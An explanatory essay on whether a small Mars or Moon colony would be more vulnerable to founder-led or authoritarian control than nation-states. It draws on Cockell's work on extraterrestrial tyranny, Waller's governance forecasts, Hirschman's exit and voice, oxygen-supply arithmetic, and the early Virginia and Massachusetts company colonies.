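# Would a small off-world colony be more vulnerable to founder-led or authoritarian control than existing nation-states?

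## The question and the checks that limit rulers

An off-world colony is a permanent human settlement beyond Earth, usually imagined on the Moon or Mars. Nobody has built one, but planners and critics already argue about who would govern it. A recurring worry is that a handful of people, or a single founder who paid for the rockets, could rule without checks more easily there than in a country on Earth.

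Charles Cockell, a scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in his *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) that the space environment itself encourages tyranny, because its harshness and distances push people towards isolation and economic self-reliance. He thought that the survival of liberty on Earth might ultimately depend on its spread in space. In a 2019 interview with the magazine Quillette about what happens when one company or government controls the oxygen, water and food, he called space inherently prone to tyranny. Other critics worry more about who owns the colony than about its environment. Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* describes settlers who borrow the fare and in effect become the company's indentured servants, though it calls this future avoidable. The MIT Media Lab says that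 work on the Moon or Mars needs concentrated capital and tight operational control, and that few actors have both.

Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, said in 2016 that Martians would probably vote directly on their laws, because direct democracy leaves less room for corruption. He also joked about being king of Mars. Cosmic Log's *What will politics look like on other planets?* (2026) reports both remarks, along with the view of the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra, who expects a patchwork of legal agreements carried over from Earth at first, rather than an emperor or a billionaire in charge. Scholars' proposals also vary, from direct democracy through rule by experts to openly authoritarian government, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026).

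Some of this is a dispute about facts. A good deal of it, though, comes from people using "vulnerable" for different things.

### Chance, harm and duration

A colony could be more vulnerable than a country because a small group is more likely to take unaccountable power there, would do more harm while it ruled, or would take longer to remove. A high risk in one of these respects does not imply a high risk in the others. A domineering commander may well control a lunar base of twelve people, but only for a year if the crew then flies home. A long-established democracy may be very unlikely to fall to a strongman, but if it does, removing him may take decades.

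The long-run share of time a place spends under unaccountable rule depends on how often it falls under such rule and how long each spell lasts. Suppose a freely governed place has a probability *a* of falling under unaccountable rule in any year, and a place already under such rule has a probability *r* of escaping it. The share is then *a*/(*a* + *r*). If *a* is 1% and *r* is 10%, so that a spell lasts ten years on average, the share is about 9%. If the average spell lasts fifty years instead (*r* = 2%), the share rises to 33%. It also rises to 33% if the average spell stays at ten years but a takeover is five times as likely. These inputs are invented, but for any inputs, multiplying the average spell length by some number raises the share as much as multiplying the yearly chance of a takeover by the same number.

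Removal matters even more for a founder's colony than the formula implies, because the colony starts under its founder's control. The open question is how that control could end.

Harm per person is a fairer measure than total harm for comparing a colony with a nation-state. A tyrant over 500 settlers cannot hurt as many people as a tyrant over 50 million citizens, so total harm will nearly always be lower in the colony. Harm per person is also the measure a prospective settler would care about.

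### Authoritarian rule and founder control

Authoritarian rule is government in which the people cannot choose or remove their top leaders through competitive elections with broad suffrage. This definition follows Waller's *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, which takes it from current political science, where "authoritarian" covers every political order that is not an electoral democracy and carries no moral judgement. Waller notes that companies and military hierarchies are authoritarian by analogy, although they are not sovereign. He predicts that mission hierarchy and residents' inability to leave will make authoritarian rule the norm in early settlements. This prediction is less alarming than it sounds, because the description would also fit an Antarctic station with an appointed leader. An unelected leader becomes a problem if the people under that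 leader have no other protection.

Founder control is power held by the person or small group who created and financed a settlement or company, and that others cannot take away. At SpaceX, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that only the holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. SpaceX stated in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval."

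Founder-led and authoritarian control often go together, but either can exist without the other. A colony might elect its mayor while its founder still owns the air plant. A junta or party can also rule without a founder's involvement.

Neither term describes how well anyone governs. A founder might pay generously, keep the habitat safe and listen to complaints, and the settlers might be happier than most people on Earth. But all of this would depend on one person's character, and the settlers would have no remedy if the founder changed, or died and left the shares to a worse heir. Shareholders can likewise be delighted with their returns but unable to dismiss the chief executive if the returns stop.

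### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for such remedies come from the economist Albert Hirschman. A diner whose favourite restaurant gets worse can eat somewhere else, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to the owner, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman developed these ideas mainly for firms in a 1970 book, and *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) applied them to governments.

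Exit can restrain a ruler directly. Hirschman cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families left a chief who demanded too much or could not find enough food, and joined a better-run band. People can also restrain a ruler by moving their wealth. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move money abroad without a trace, because princes could no longer seize that money at will and had to govern more sensibly.

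But rulers can respond to departures by changing policy or by stopping people from leaving. Between 1956 and 1961 Ireland lost about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year, mostly to Britain, and the alarm helped produce a national economic plan that no party opposed. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany in the same decade, built the Berlin Wall. The possibility of leaving therefore restrains only rulers who cannot prevent it, and whoever operated the only ships off Mars could prevent it without building a wall.

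It is harder to predict whether colonists who can't leave would speak up more or less. Hirschman found that exit often weakens voice. Many of Europe's reformers and revolutionaries left for America, and authoritarian governments have deported opponents to weaken dissent at home. He expected owners of capital in the largest countries to speak up more because they felt they had nowhere else to go. By that logic, a colony nobody can leave might be unusually argumentative. Waller expects the opposite, since dissent in a lethal environment can look like a danger to everyone. Both could be right about different colonies, depending on whether speaking up is safe.

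### Five checks on a ruler

Exit and voice do not exhaust what holds rulers back. Three more checks matter in a small settlement, which makes five:

- Exit is the ability to leave a place or organisation at a bearable cost. A tenant with a bad landlord rents another flat.
- Voice is the ability to object and change decisions from within, by vote, speech, petition or organisation. Parents who dislike how a school is run vote out its board.
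- The bargaining power of labour is what workers can win because the ruler needs their work. A restaurant's only cook asks for Sundays off and gets them.
- Divided control of essentials means that no one person or body holds everything people need to live. A family with a separate landlord, employer and grocer can quarrel with any one of them and still eat.
- Outside enforcement is the power of a distant state, court or parent organisation to overrule or remove local rulers. Head office sacks a branch manager who cheats the staff.

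Not all of these checks would be weak off Earth. Even Waller, who expects authoritarian rule, thinks that settlers with scarce skills would have a lot of bargaining power, perhaps enough to win guild-like chambers that represent each profession. Control of essentials looks more worrying. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025) accepts that some emergencies will need decisions too fast for a group vote, but warns that a malevolent group could use its control of technical infrastructure for political ends. The same authority serves both purposes, since anyone who can seal a compartment in thirty seconds to stop a leak can also use that power to shut protesters in.

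The checks can also fail together. In most countries, employers, water companies, courts and airlines are under separate control, so a would-be ruler has to take them over one at a time. In an outpost, a single organisation might employ everyone, produce the air and own the ship home. An assessment of a colony's checks therefore needs to consider how many of them a single takeover would remove, as well as which ones exist on paper.

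### Distance, air and the size of the settlement

Dawn's *SpaceX to give out bonus when 1m humans settle on Mars* gives the distance to Mars as about 225 million kilometres, which light and radio signals take twelve and a half minutes to cover. The one-way delay varies from about 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move, so a question and its answer can take about 45 minutes.

People would take far longer than radio signals to reach Mars. Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth catches up with Mars about every 26 months, and a ship can make the crossing on a reasonable amount of fuel only around those times. The trip itself takes roughly six to nine months. A government on Earth could therefore learn of a coup within the hour but have nobody on the ground for up to three years. The Moon is about three days away, with launches possible in any month and a signal delay of just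 over a second, so the ability to leave and outside enforcement should both be much stronger checks on rulers there.

Neither the Moon nor Mars has breathable air. The Moon has practically no atmosphere, and Mars has a thin one, mostly carbon dioxide, at less than a hundredth of Earth's surface pressure. A settler who leaves a habitat in protest needs a spacesuit and must soon be let into someone else's habitat.

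The checks on a colony's rulers would depend as much on its size as on its distance from Earth. An outpost of tens to hundreds of people would be a workplace. Its staff would be on contracts and mostly expect to go home, and the sponsor on Earth could replace the commander or withhold supplies. A dependent town of thousands would still rely on cargo from Earth, but it would have families and, in time, children who never signed a contract. A self-sufficient city, perhaps of a million, could survive indefinitely without that cargo. Earth would then have lost its main leverage, but a city that large could have rival employers, several air plants and organised parties of its own. If outside enforcement is strongest early and internal checks are strongest late, the dependent town may be the most vulnerable of the three, because its people would be too settled to leave easily and too few to divide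 power. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt that one answer fits colonies of every size.

The larger stages are also a long way off. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reported that Musk hopes to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. Musk himself called that figure rather outrageous, given that only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon. Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, described a share award that specifies a million Martian colonists, but the rocket that would carry them was still making test flights in June 2026. Dawn noted that most experts think a Martian population of that size is at least decades away. The colony would have to raise children, and Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out that nobody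 has tested whether humans can reproduce and thrive on another planet.

### Arguing from analogy, and compared with what

No off-world colony exists to observe, so the evidence consists of reasoning and comparison with places that did exist. A comparison is useful when the causes of events in the old case would also operate in the new one. A shared label is not enough, since "colony" covers both seventeenth-century Virginia, where people could breathe outdoors, and a pressurised dome on a world where they could not.

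Hirschman warns against reading too much into one shared feature. Historians have credited open land with producing American democracy, because dissatisfied people could move to the frontier. Other scholars have held that open land encouraged slavery, because lords whose labourers could leave and farm for themselves had a motive to bind them by force. The same condition led to opposite results, depending on what else was present. Mars has plenty of empty land, but it would not count as open in this sense because none of that land will support a person who leaves the colony.

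If rulers abused settlers in a colony that was easier to leave than Mars would be, the case is stronger evidence for the worry about authoritarian control than it first appears. Cases where settlers won their freedom because they could leave give little reason to expect that Martians would win theirs. But Waller concedes that messages between Earth and a settlement would travel far faster than they did in the age of sail, so a governor would find it harder to hide abuses from his superiors.

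The answer also depends on which nation-states the colony is compared with. They range from stable democracies, where voters regularly remove governments, to dictatorships, where nobody can. A colony could easily be worse than Norway and better than North Korea. For someone deciding whether to go, the relevant baseline is the country they would leave, which for many early settlers would probably be a stable democracy. A second comparison, with the full range of present-day states, sets a much lower standard. Age matters too, because a colony in its first decade would have had no time to build courts, parties or habits of opposition, as was true of most countries at that age.

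## A sealed settlement that depends on central life support

Charles Cockell, the Edinburgh scientist, has argued in essays and books since 2008 that space is prone to tyranny. His argument starts from the lethal environment and does not depend on a wicked founder. Most of its steps describe people taking sensible precautions.

### From safety rules to tyranny

A careless smoker who might burn down a house on Earth could kill everyone in a pressurised habitat. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), Cockell therefore expected that settlers would need more regulation than people have ever lived under, even at polar stations. Somebody would have to inspect the seals, decide who may open an airlock and ration power during a fault.

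Those jobs would give their holders power, because settlers would depend on one another for almost everything. Petty officials on Earth also misuse safety rules to punish critics, but their victims can usually find work in another town or appeal to people those officials don't control. Cockell thought space would weaken or remove such protections against tyranny.

Cockell argued in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009) that authorities in such a settlement would deliberately restrict freedom, and that people living in confinement would come to expect less of it. A child raised entirely in corridors, for example, may not miss being able to walk out of the front door. In 2008 he had written that children born in space would be "the first humans to be reared in cages". His 2010 *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* added a cultural cause.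 Physical conditions would lead settlers to do things revolutionaries have traditionally done, such as inventing a new calendar, and he thought that tyranny would flourish in a society so new.

Laws could guard against all this, but Cockell expected a space settlement to need so many safeguards that they would probably become a form of despotism themselves. For example, a settlement might appoint inspectors to stop the air company from cheating, and let them enter any home and read any meter, but the settlers would then need protection from the inspectors.

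The 2008 essay predicted "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive". Cockell (2022), summarising his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, was less gloomy. He still called centralised power inevitable, because anarchy would end in disaster, but also beneficial, and he denied that it had to lead to tyranny. Planners should assume that tyranny will emerge and build in checks beforehand.

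The later version is easier to defend. Lethal surroundings call for strict rules, but those rules amount to tyranny only when the people who enforce them answer to nobody. Airline passengers obey strict rules without living under a tyrant, although they can leave after a few hours and settlers could not.

Settlers may find it hard to tell which rules they need. Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, points out that people who compare their lives with life on Earth may mistake a necessary rule for oppression. They could also make the opposite mistake and obey a ruler who has invented a danger. Stephen Baxter, a science fiction writer who contributed to the same book, discusses Tom Godwin's 1954 story "The Cold Equations", in which a young stowaway has to leave a small spaceship through the airlock because it lacks the fuel to carry her. The critic Paul Kincaid objected to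 the common reading of the story as a lesson about nature's indifference, arguing that human decisions killed her. Baxter notes that the ship's operators had relied on a sign to keep stowaways out. He gives the authoritarian version of the reasoning: "Because there is vacuum beyond that bulkhead, you must do as I say." Settlers who understand the machinery can at least ask who chose its design and whether that design was necessary.

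### Who holds power over oxygen

Cockell thinks oxygen production shows the danger of monopoly most clearly. He observes in *Human Governance Beyond Earth* (2015) that people who run short of food or water have some time to find more, while people without oxygen die within minutes. Adam Stevens, a contributor to that volume, considered what would happen to settlers' freedom if oxygen were scarce, priced by a market, or abundant.

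If oxygen is scarce, somebody has to ration it, and that gives power to whichever government or company runs the oxygen plant. Stevens expected scarcity to divide settlers into classes by wealth and even by genetics. A big man with a fast metabolism uses more oxygen than a small woman at rest, so he would cost more to keep alive.

In a market, settlers would buy their oxygen and adjust their habits to its price, perhaps by giving up running. The sellers' power would depend on how many there were. A single seller would have much the same hold over people as a rationing office. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* lists monopoly and price swings alongside scarcity among the life-threatening risks of manufactured air. Reed (2019), in *Extraterrestrial dictatorship or democracy?*, expects private firms to make oxygen and water with expensive, heavily automated equipment, which would make it hard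 for a small competitor to start up.

If oxygen were abundant, nobody would bother to meter it, and threatening to withhold a ration would no longer work. Cockell adds that without abundant oxygen, perhaps only scientists, explorers and people paid to go would want to live in space. A founder who wants a city therefore has a commercial reason to produce plenty of oxygen. Abundance would remove the ordinary pressures of price and rationing, but all the oxygen could still come from one plant with one owner. Settlers would need divided control of the supply to protect them if that owner became hostile.

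### Crews and companies as governments

Waller, a political scientist, expects authoritarian rule to be normal in early settlements because of how the organisations behind them are run. A settlement would grow out of a crew, and someone on Earth appoints a crew's commander. A democratic sponsor would not necessarily change this, since Americans elect their president but not the commander of a military base or a NASA mission. A corporate sponsor would bring its own hierarchy, in which the main shareholders choose a board, which chooses the executives.

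On Earth, a company has to obey national law and cannot run its own territory by force. Waller argues that the same company on Mars would look much more like a state, because it could not refer every decision back to Earth. Enforcing Earth's laws there would be very expensive, and a settlement of a few hundred people could hardly spare anyone to be a prisoner or a guard. In Hirschman's terms, he argues, most settlers would be left with loyalty, because they would have no exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) would be risky.

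Waller describes three forms of rule that could result, and expects real settlements to mix them:

- Militarised rule gives nearly every settler a post in a single chain of command. Officers make the decisions, and complaints have nowhere to go except to the sponsor.
- Exclusive oligarchy puts a small council in charge, perhaps the heads of the air plant, medical service and research programme. The other settlers have no share in government.
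- Vocational corporatism organises settlers by occupation. Each group runs its own affairs and sends representatives to a common chamber. "Corporatism" here refers to occupational bodies, rather like guilds, and has nothing to do with business corporations.

Waller thinks oligarchy is the most plausible form of government, because corporate sponsors would bring their boardroom habits with them. He doubts that military rule would last. An aircraft carrier can run on strict hierarchy because its sailors go home after some months, but a settlement would include children and others who hold no post. Succession would also be awkward if commanders rotated in and out from Earth while everyone below them stayed.

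Waller's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. He considers settlements of tens to hundreds of people, roughly between the 2040s and the 2090s, whose members have little chance of returning to Earth. He also assumes that Earth cannot effectively govern them, and that their sponsors are major states, bodies such as the European Union, or companies run by billionaires. These assumptions rule out exit and most outside enforcement from the start. The model therefore does not cover a lunar base with regular flights home or a Martian outpost that still answers to its sponsor. Waller accepts that religious groups or refugees might choose democracy, but he expects them to face the same pressures later.

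Waller concedes that skilled settlers would have bargaining power, which makes his forecast less certain. If a colony's only surgeons and reactor engineers can win a chamber for their professions, they might be able to secure competitive elections too. Waller answers that open political competition would be dangerous in a fragile habitat. It could be, but it is also dangerous when people don't speak up about problems. Airlines began training crews to do so after a series of crashes in the 1970s in which junior crew noticed a problem but failed to press the captain about it. A colony that punished people for reporting bad news would probably have more accidents, so a sensible ruler would have a reason to tolerate technical complaints, though perhaps not complaints about the ruler.

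### How long the air would last

The threat to cut off the air would work differently depending on how long the settlers could survive. NASA planners commonly assume that a person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day and breathes out about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide. Suppose each settler has 100 cubic metres of air, about the volume of a 40-square-metre flat, at Earth's normal pressure and room temperature. That much air contains about 4,160 moles of gas (a mole is a fixed number of molecules). If every life-support machine stops, the air changes each day by:

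- Carbon dioxide: 1,000 g ÷ 44 g per mole ≈ 22.7 moles, so its share of the air rises by about 0.55 percentage points.
- Oxygen: 840 g ÷ 32 g per mole ≈ 26.3 moles, so its share falls by about 0.63 percentage points.

American workplace rules limit average carbon dioxide exposure over a working day to 0.5%, and safety officials class 4% as immediately dangerous to life or health. Oxygen makes up about 21% of normal air, and people start to think and move badly at around 16%. The table shows how long it takes to reach each level in a flat and in a sealed room a tenth of the size.

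| Air per person | Carbon dioxide reaches 0.5% | Carbon dioxide reaches 4% | Oxygen falls to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cubic metres | 22 hours | 7 days | 8 days |
| 10 cubic metres | 2 hours | 18 hours | 19 hours |

Cockell's "within minutes" is right for a settler who loses pressure or is caught outside without a suit. If someone switched off the machines in a roomy habitat, the people inside would survive for about a week, during which they could negotiate, repair the machines or storm the control room. Help from Earth could reach the Moon in about three days if a rocket and crew were standing by. It could not reach Mars in time, so outside enforcement against this kind of coercion would be practically impossible there.

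Settlers who made their own oxygen would be much harder to threaten. NASA's MOXIE, an experiment about the size of a car battery on the Perseverance rover, made oxygen from Mars's carbon dioxide between 2021 and 2023. One person would need three such units running day and night at MOXIE's best rate of 12 grams an hour, or six at the 6 grams an hour that NASA originally aimed for. MOXIE made 122 grams in total, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours.

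Each unit drew roughly 300 watts, so three would need nearly a kilowatt around the clock. A household with its own oxygen machines but not its own power supply would still depend on whoever ran the power station. It would also need to remove carbon dioxide from its rooms, because the gas would become dangerous at about the same time as the lack of oxygen.

### Denying air to one person

A ruler could not easily punish a single critic by cutting off the air, because everyone under the same dome breathes it, including the guards and the ruler's own family. Shutting down the air plant would endanger all of them, so people might reasonably doubt that the ruler would carry out a threat to do it.

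Sealed modules would change this. Engineers have good reasons to divide a habitat, since a fire or leak in one part then need not kill people in the rest. But the same doors would let a ruler cut off one district or one flat, and a person locked in a room of 10 cubic metres would be in serious danger within a day. Governments on Earth have needed soldiers to besiege rebellious towns, but in a habitat a few people who controlled the doors and vents could do it. The threat would be more believable if the rulers lived in a module with its own air supply, so settlers should want their leaders to depend on the same machines as everybody else.

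A ruler might never need to interfere with the air supply to control settlers. Cockell thinks would-be tyrants would try to control the supply and repair of spacesuits, because a settler without a suit cannot even walk to the next habitat. Refusing someone a suit or a seat in a rover would attract less attention than suffocating them and be easier to explain as a safety measure. The ruler could also take away a critic's job or housing. These methods are probably more useful for everyday control than cutting off air, because a ruler can use them against one person at a time and reverse them when that person gives in.

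### Sabotage and strikes

A fragile habitat would expose rulers to danger as well. Cockell (2016), in *Dissent, Revolution and Liberty Beyond Earth*, warns that a revolution that damaged the structure might kill everyone, and expects cautious authorities to use that risk to justify suppressing dissent. But Tony Milligan, a philosopher who wrote chapters for this volume and for *Human Governance Beyond Earth*, argues that authoritarian governments tend to produce a counter-culture of people who resent them. On Earth that resentment can take a long time to become an upheaval, but in a space settlement deep and widespread disaffection could be lethal. A government that rules by force might therefore fail to provide the security it promises.

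Milligan is right that rulers would have to care what the maintenance crew thought of them. They might respond by listening, or by putting cameras in every corridor and searching everyone who went near the air plant. The threat of sabotage has the same weakness as the threat to cut off the air, since a saboteur would endanger friends and family along with the ruler. Mutual danger might deter a massacre or a civil war, but it would do much less to stop a ruler who took away a little freedom each year, because no single step would justify risking the dome.

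Strikes would be a more usable form of pressure. Schwartz (2016) argues in *Lunar Labor Relations* that at least some strikes by essential workers on the Moon would be morally permissible. He compares them with strikes in medicine, where doctors and nurses are not the only people with a duty to provide care. An employer who refuses to pay for safe staffing, for example, shares responsibility for what happens when the staff walk out.

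Even a permissible strike may not be effective. *How to Prevent Strikes and Revolts in Space*, an article in L5 News, the magazine of a society that campaigned for space colonies, considered workers who run satellites that beam solar power to Earth. Striking colonists might hold out for a long time and lose the company a lot of revenue. But a design study found that each satellite would be automated enough for one operator to monitor, so supervisors could keep the power flowing during a strike. The same could be true of an air plant. Workers would have more bargaining power if they ran greenhouses that needed daily tending than if they ran a machine that worked for months by itself, and robots could reduce that power further.

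Strikers would also face pressure from their neighbours. Andrew Thomas, another contributor to the 2016 volume, examines how the fear of becoming an outsider can keep people from dissenting in a confined settlement. Cockell cites a history of Arctic Inuit communities that kept the peace mainly through ridicule and ostracism, and sometimes through banishment or execution. Such pressure can arise without a founder or dictator, and it could make a colony oppressive even if its elections were fair. A ruler could also exploit it by describing critics as a danger to everyone's children.

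Milligan proposes a compromise called "constrained dissent", which includes strikes, occupations and civil disobedience but excludes recklessly endangering others. Cockell similarly suggests written rules that forbid destructive violence and openly permit peaceful disobedience. Such rules would help the more moderate protesters, because a safety officer could no longer treat every protest as an attack on the habitat. They would work only if someone other than the safety officer decided which protests were reckless.

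### Freedom engineering and its limits

Cockell's remedy is to design the settlement so that nobody can easily control what people need to live, an approach he calls freedom engineering. *Freedom Engineering*, a Ground Based Space Matters blog post about one of his talks, lists many small oxygen producers, several production methods, simple equipment and spare capacity. Each habitat on Mars might have its own version of MOXIE. Spare capacity matters because a ruler who held three of five oxygen plants could cause a shortage if the other two could not supply everybody. Spacesuits should be plentiful, reliable, easy to put on and able to support long trips.

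Engineers already duplicate vital equipment for safety, so designing for safety and designing for freedom often lead to the same result, but the two aims can also conflict. In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell gives the example of cameras and microphones that monitor a habitat for structural damage. A safety engineer might want them everywhere, but they would also let the authorities watch and listen to residents. A freedom engineer would use fewer, and would presumably have to accept more risk of missing a crack.

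Cockell would require every settlement to have enough basic oxygen capacity to keep its people alive, and would encourage a private market on top of that. He would also like several companies to run ships and landing sites, so that no single provider controls the way home. He also proposes that settlers chosen by lot sit in on meetings about oxygen and water and publish reports, that local newspapers investigate the plant, and that safety officials serve limited terms. These measures would strengthen residents' voice, which hardware cannot do by itself, since a resident with a private oxygen machine could survive a dispute with the government and still have no vote.

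The interviewer objected that an early settlement might not be able to afford all this before tyranny took hold. Cockell replied that liberty is never cheap, but that much of the spending would go on backup equipment the settlement needed anyway. His reply is fair for a second or third oxygen plant, but less convincing for a machine in every home. At MOXIE's best rate, 100 people would need about 300 units, drawing close to 90 kilowatts, and a few large plants would almost certainly be easier to maintain.

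Some bottlenecks would remain however many machines a settlement had. MOXIE passes hot gas through cells made with zirconium oxide ceramic, and Ground Based Space Matters warns that no would-be tyrant should control the supply of that material. The same goes for compressors, filters, software and electricity. Suppose a settlement has five oxygen plants and a would-be ruler has an independent 20% chance of capturing each. The chance of capturing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if all five depend on one store of spare cells, and the ruler has a 20% chance of seizing it, the chance of controlling all the oxygen is at least 20%, though the ruler would have to wait for the working cells to wear out. These probabilities are invented, but the gap between them shows why it matters to trace each vital supply back to its source. Until a colony could make its own parts, that source would often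 be a cargo ship from Earth.

The Moon has almost no atmosphere, so a machine like MOXIE would be useless there, and settlers would have to extract oxygen from rock or ice. That would probably require larger plants with fewer owners. Lunar settlers might therefore find it harder than Martians would to make their own air, though they might find it easier to leave a bad ruler.

Cockell admits that a determined despot with enough support could still take over. He aims to increase the number of things that would have to go wrong first. But even with excellent engineering, three air companies would offer little protection if one founder controlled all of them. Erik Persson, in *Human Governance Beyond Earth*, proposes keeping lawmakers separate from the people who make the profits, probably through an elected civil government. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, looks to federal institutions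 above the individual settlement.

All of these protections cost money at a stage when the sponsor is paying. A founder who wanted to keep control could approve the backup machinery needed for safety and refuse anything that only made the settlers more independent. Settlers would have the best chance of changing the design before they left Earth, while they could still refuse to go.

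## Virginia and Massachusetts: company colonies that gained assemblies

European states gave private firms, known as chartered companies, the right to settle and rule territory overseas. Some of these companies governed parts of Asia and Africa for generations without letting the inhabitants vote, but two colonies founded by English companies in North America soon gained elected assemblies. Virginia had one in 1619, twelve years after the Virginia Company of London founded Jamestown, and Massachusetts Bay had one in 1634, four years after its main group of settlers landed. Neither company set out to create a democracy, and they conceded assemblies for different reasons.

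### Virginia under martial law

James I's charter of 1606 promised settlers, and any children born in Virginia, the same liberties as people living in England. The Virginia 350th Anniversary Celebration Corporation's *The Three Charters of the Virginia Company of London* (2011) reprints the charter along with the King's instructions, which gave the colony a council of up to thirteen members. The council would choose a president for a year at a time and could remove him. Juries of twelve would try capital crimes. But the settlers did not elect the council, which governed badly.

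A second charter replaced it in 1609. The University of Groningen's *The Second Virginia Charter 1609* describes the result as a governor with absolute power, acting under the company's council in England. The charter repeated the promise of English liberties, but it also gave the company's officers "full and absolute power" to punish, pardon and rule the settlers, and let the governor use martial law against rebellion or mutiny. The company told its new governor, Sir Thomas Gates, to consult a local council, but even a unanimous council could not overrule him, so nobody in Virginia could make him respect the settlers' liberties.

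Gates arrived in May 1610, after a winter of famine that only about sixty colonists survived. He and his successors imposed a legal code, which Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Summarie of the Marshall Lawes* calls the earliest surviving body of English-language laws in the Western Hemisphere. The text in Teaching American History's *Articles, Laws, and Orders, Divine, Politic, and Martial for the Colony* sets the death penalty for running away to Powhatan, the most powerful local chief, for taking a ship out of the river without leave, and for killing one's own chicken without permission. Anyone who criticised the colony's officers, the company's council in London or its promotional books faced three whippings for a first offence, three years of forced labour in the galleys for a second and death for a third. Ministers had to read the whole code aloud every Sunday.

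The fullest account of how officers enforced it comes from the "Ancient Planters", early settlers who were still alive in 1624. Their declaration, in Project Gutenberg's *Colonial Records of Virginia*, describes officers burning starving runaways to death, shooting or hanging men who tried to sail home in the colony's boats, and chaining a thief to a tree until he starved. Very few people could get permission to leave. One man's pass from the King reached him hidden in a garter to keep it from being confiscated.

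The planters had reason to exaggerate, since Virginia's leaders sent the declaration to the King because they feared that Sir Thomas Smith, who had run the company until 1619, would regain control. The declaration also repeats a story about a man who killed and ate his wife out of hunger, though an earlier company pamphlet had reported that searchers found plenty of food in his house. The planters may have got other details wrong too. But the code prescribes death for most of the acts they describe, and they said the company had printed the code with approval.

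They also accused Smith of intercepting their letters and having the governor search outgoing mail, so that nobody dared describe the colony truthfully. When Sir Thomas Dale, one of the company's own commanders, arrived in 1611, he felt so deceived that he pulled a ship's captain by the beard and threatened to hang him for vouching for Smith's cheerful reports. The planters' accusations weaken Waller's point that a Martian governor would find it hard to hide abuses from superiors on Earth, because if the planters were right, Virginia's superiors were hiding the abuses themselves. Fast messages would help settlers only if they had access to an antenna that their rulers did not control.

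### Why the Virginia Company changed course

By April 1619, after twelve years of settlers being shipped to Virginia, the planters counted only about 400 people alive there. Nikolova and Nikolova (2016), in *Suffrage, Labour Markets and Coalitions in Colonial Virginia*, cite an estimate that five out of six early migrants died within a year of arriving. Tobacco had finally given the colony something profitable to sell, but growing it took a lot of labour.

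Sir Edwin Sandys, who led the company after Smith, thought its businesses were failing for lack of workers. His remedy, according to the Library of Congress' *Evolution of the Virginia Colony, 1611-1624*, was to give 100 acres to each investor, 50 acres to each person who paid for the voyage, and another 50 for every additional person they brought. It also included an assembly elected by the inhabitants, though the governor or the company could veto its laws. Sir George Yeardley, who arrived as governor in April 1619, announced that the old "cruel laws" were over. On 30 July he and his council met in Jamestown with two elected burgesses, or representatives, from each settlement.

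The company had another reason to relax its control, because forced labour had not fed the colony and settlers evidently produced more when they could keep what they grew. Gates had earlier granted some settlers land to farm for themselves, in return for three barrels of corn and a month's work a year. Another group agreed to serve three more years in return for freedom. Yeardley freed them as agreed in 1617, during an earlier period in charge, and the planters recalled a plentiful harvest soon afterwards.

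The company's reforms, which gave newcomers land and a vote, attracted settlers. About 3,500 people left England for Virginia between 1619 and 1622, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Virginia Company*. But the colony remained dangerous. Powhatan's people killed 347 colonists in an attack in March 1622, and a list from early 1624 recorded 1,277 people living and 371 dead since the previous April.

The Privy Council, James I's senior advisers, opened an inquiry in 1623, and the Crown revoked the company's charter in May 1624. The settlers got the protection they had wanted from Smith's faction, but James did not guarantee them another assembly. Their leaders kept holding meetings, and Charles I formally authorised regular assemblies in 1639. Royal control did not always favour the settlers. In 1635 the colony's councillors arrested the governor, John Harvey, and shipped him to England, but Charles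 sent him back to Virginia.

### Massachusetts and its charter

Massachusetts Bay avoided rule by distant owners because the owners moved there. Charles I's charter of 1629 let the company's freemen, its voting members, elect a governor and a board of "assistants" every year and make laws together in a General Court. The charter did not specify where the company had to meet. That August a group of Puritan investors agreed to emigrate if they could take the charter and the company's whole government with them. John Winthrop, the new governor, took the charter to Massachusetts in 1630, and roughly a thousand settlers crossed that year.

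At first this gave a few men more power than the Virginia Company's governors had lawfully held. Only about a dozen freemen lived in the colony, and nearly all of them were officers. The same small board could tax people, write the laws and try anyone accused of breaking them, with no head office to answer to. More than a hundred settlers asked to become freemen in October 1630. The leaders admitted them the following spring, but kept lawmaking for the assistants and decided that from then on only church members could become freemen. Later applicants therefore had to be accepted by a congregation before they could vote for the colony's government.

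The freemen recovered their powers in stages. In 1632 residents of Watertown objected to paying a tax they had not agreed to, and the leaders let each town send two men to advise on taxation. The freemen also won back the right to elect the governor directly. In April 1634, men chosen by the towns asked Winthrop to show them the charter. They found that it gave the power to make laws to the General Court, which was made up of all the freemen. Winthrop replied that there were now too many freemen for that to work, and he offered a committee that could review laws but not pass any. In May the towns sent deputies who took a full part in making laws, and the freemen voted Winthrop out as governor.

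Winthrop was a founder, but other members could remove him. Each freeman had one vote, so no one could hold a controlling block like Musk's SpaceX shares, which carry ten votes each. The freemen also had a written rule that predated the dispute, and their leaders were unwilling to defy it openly once everyone had read it.

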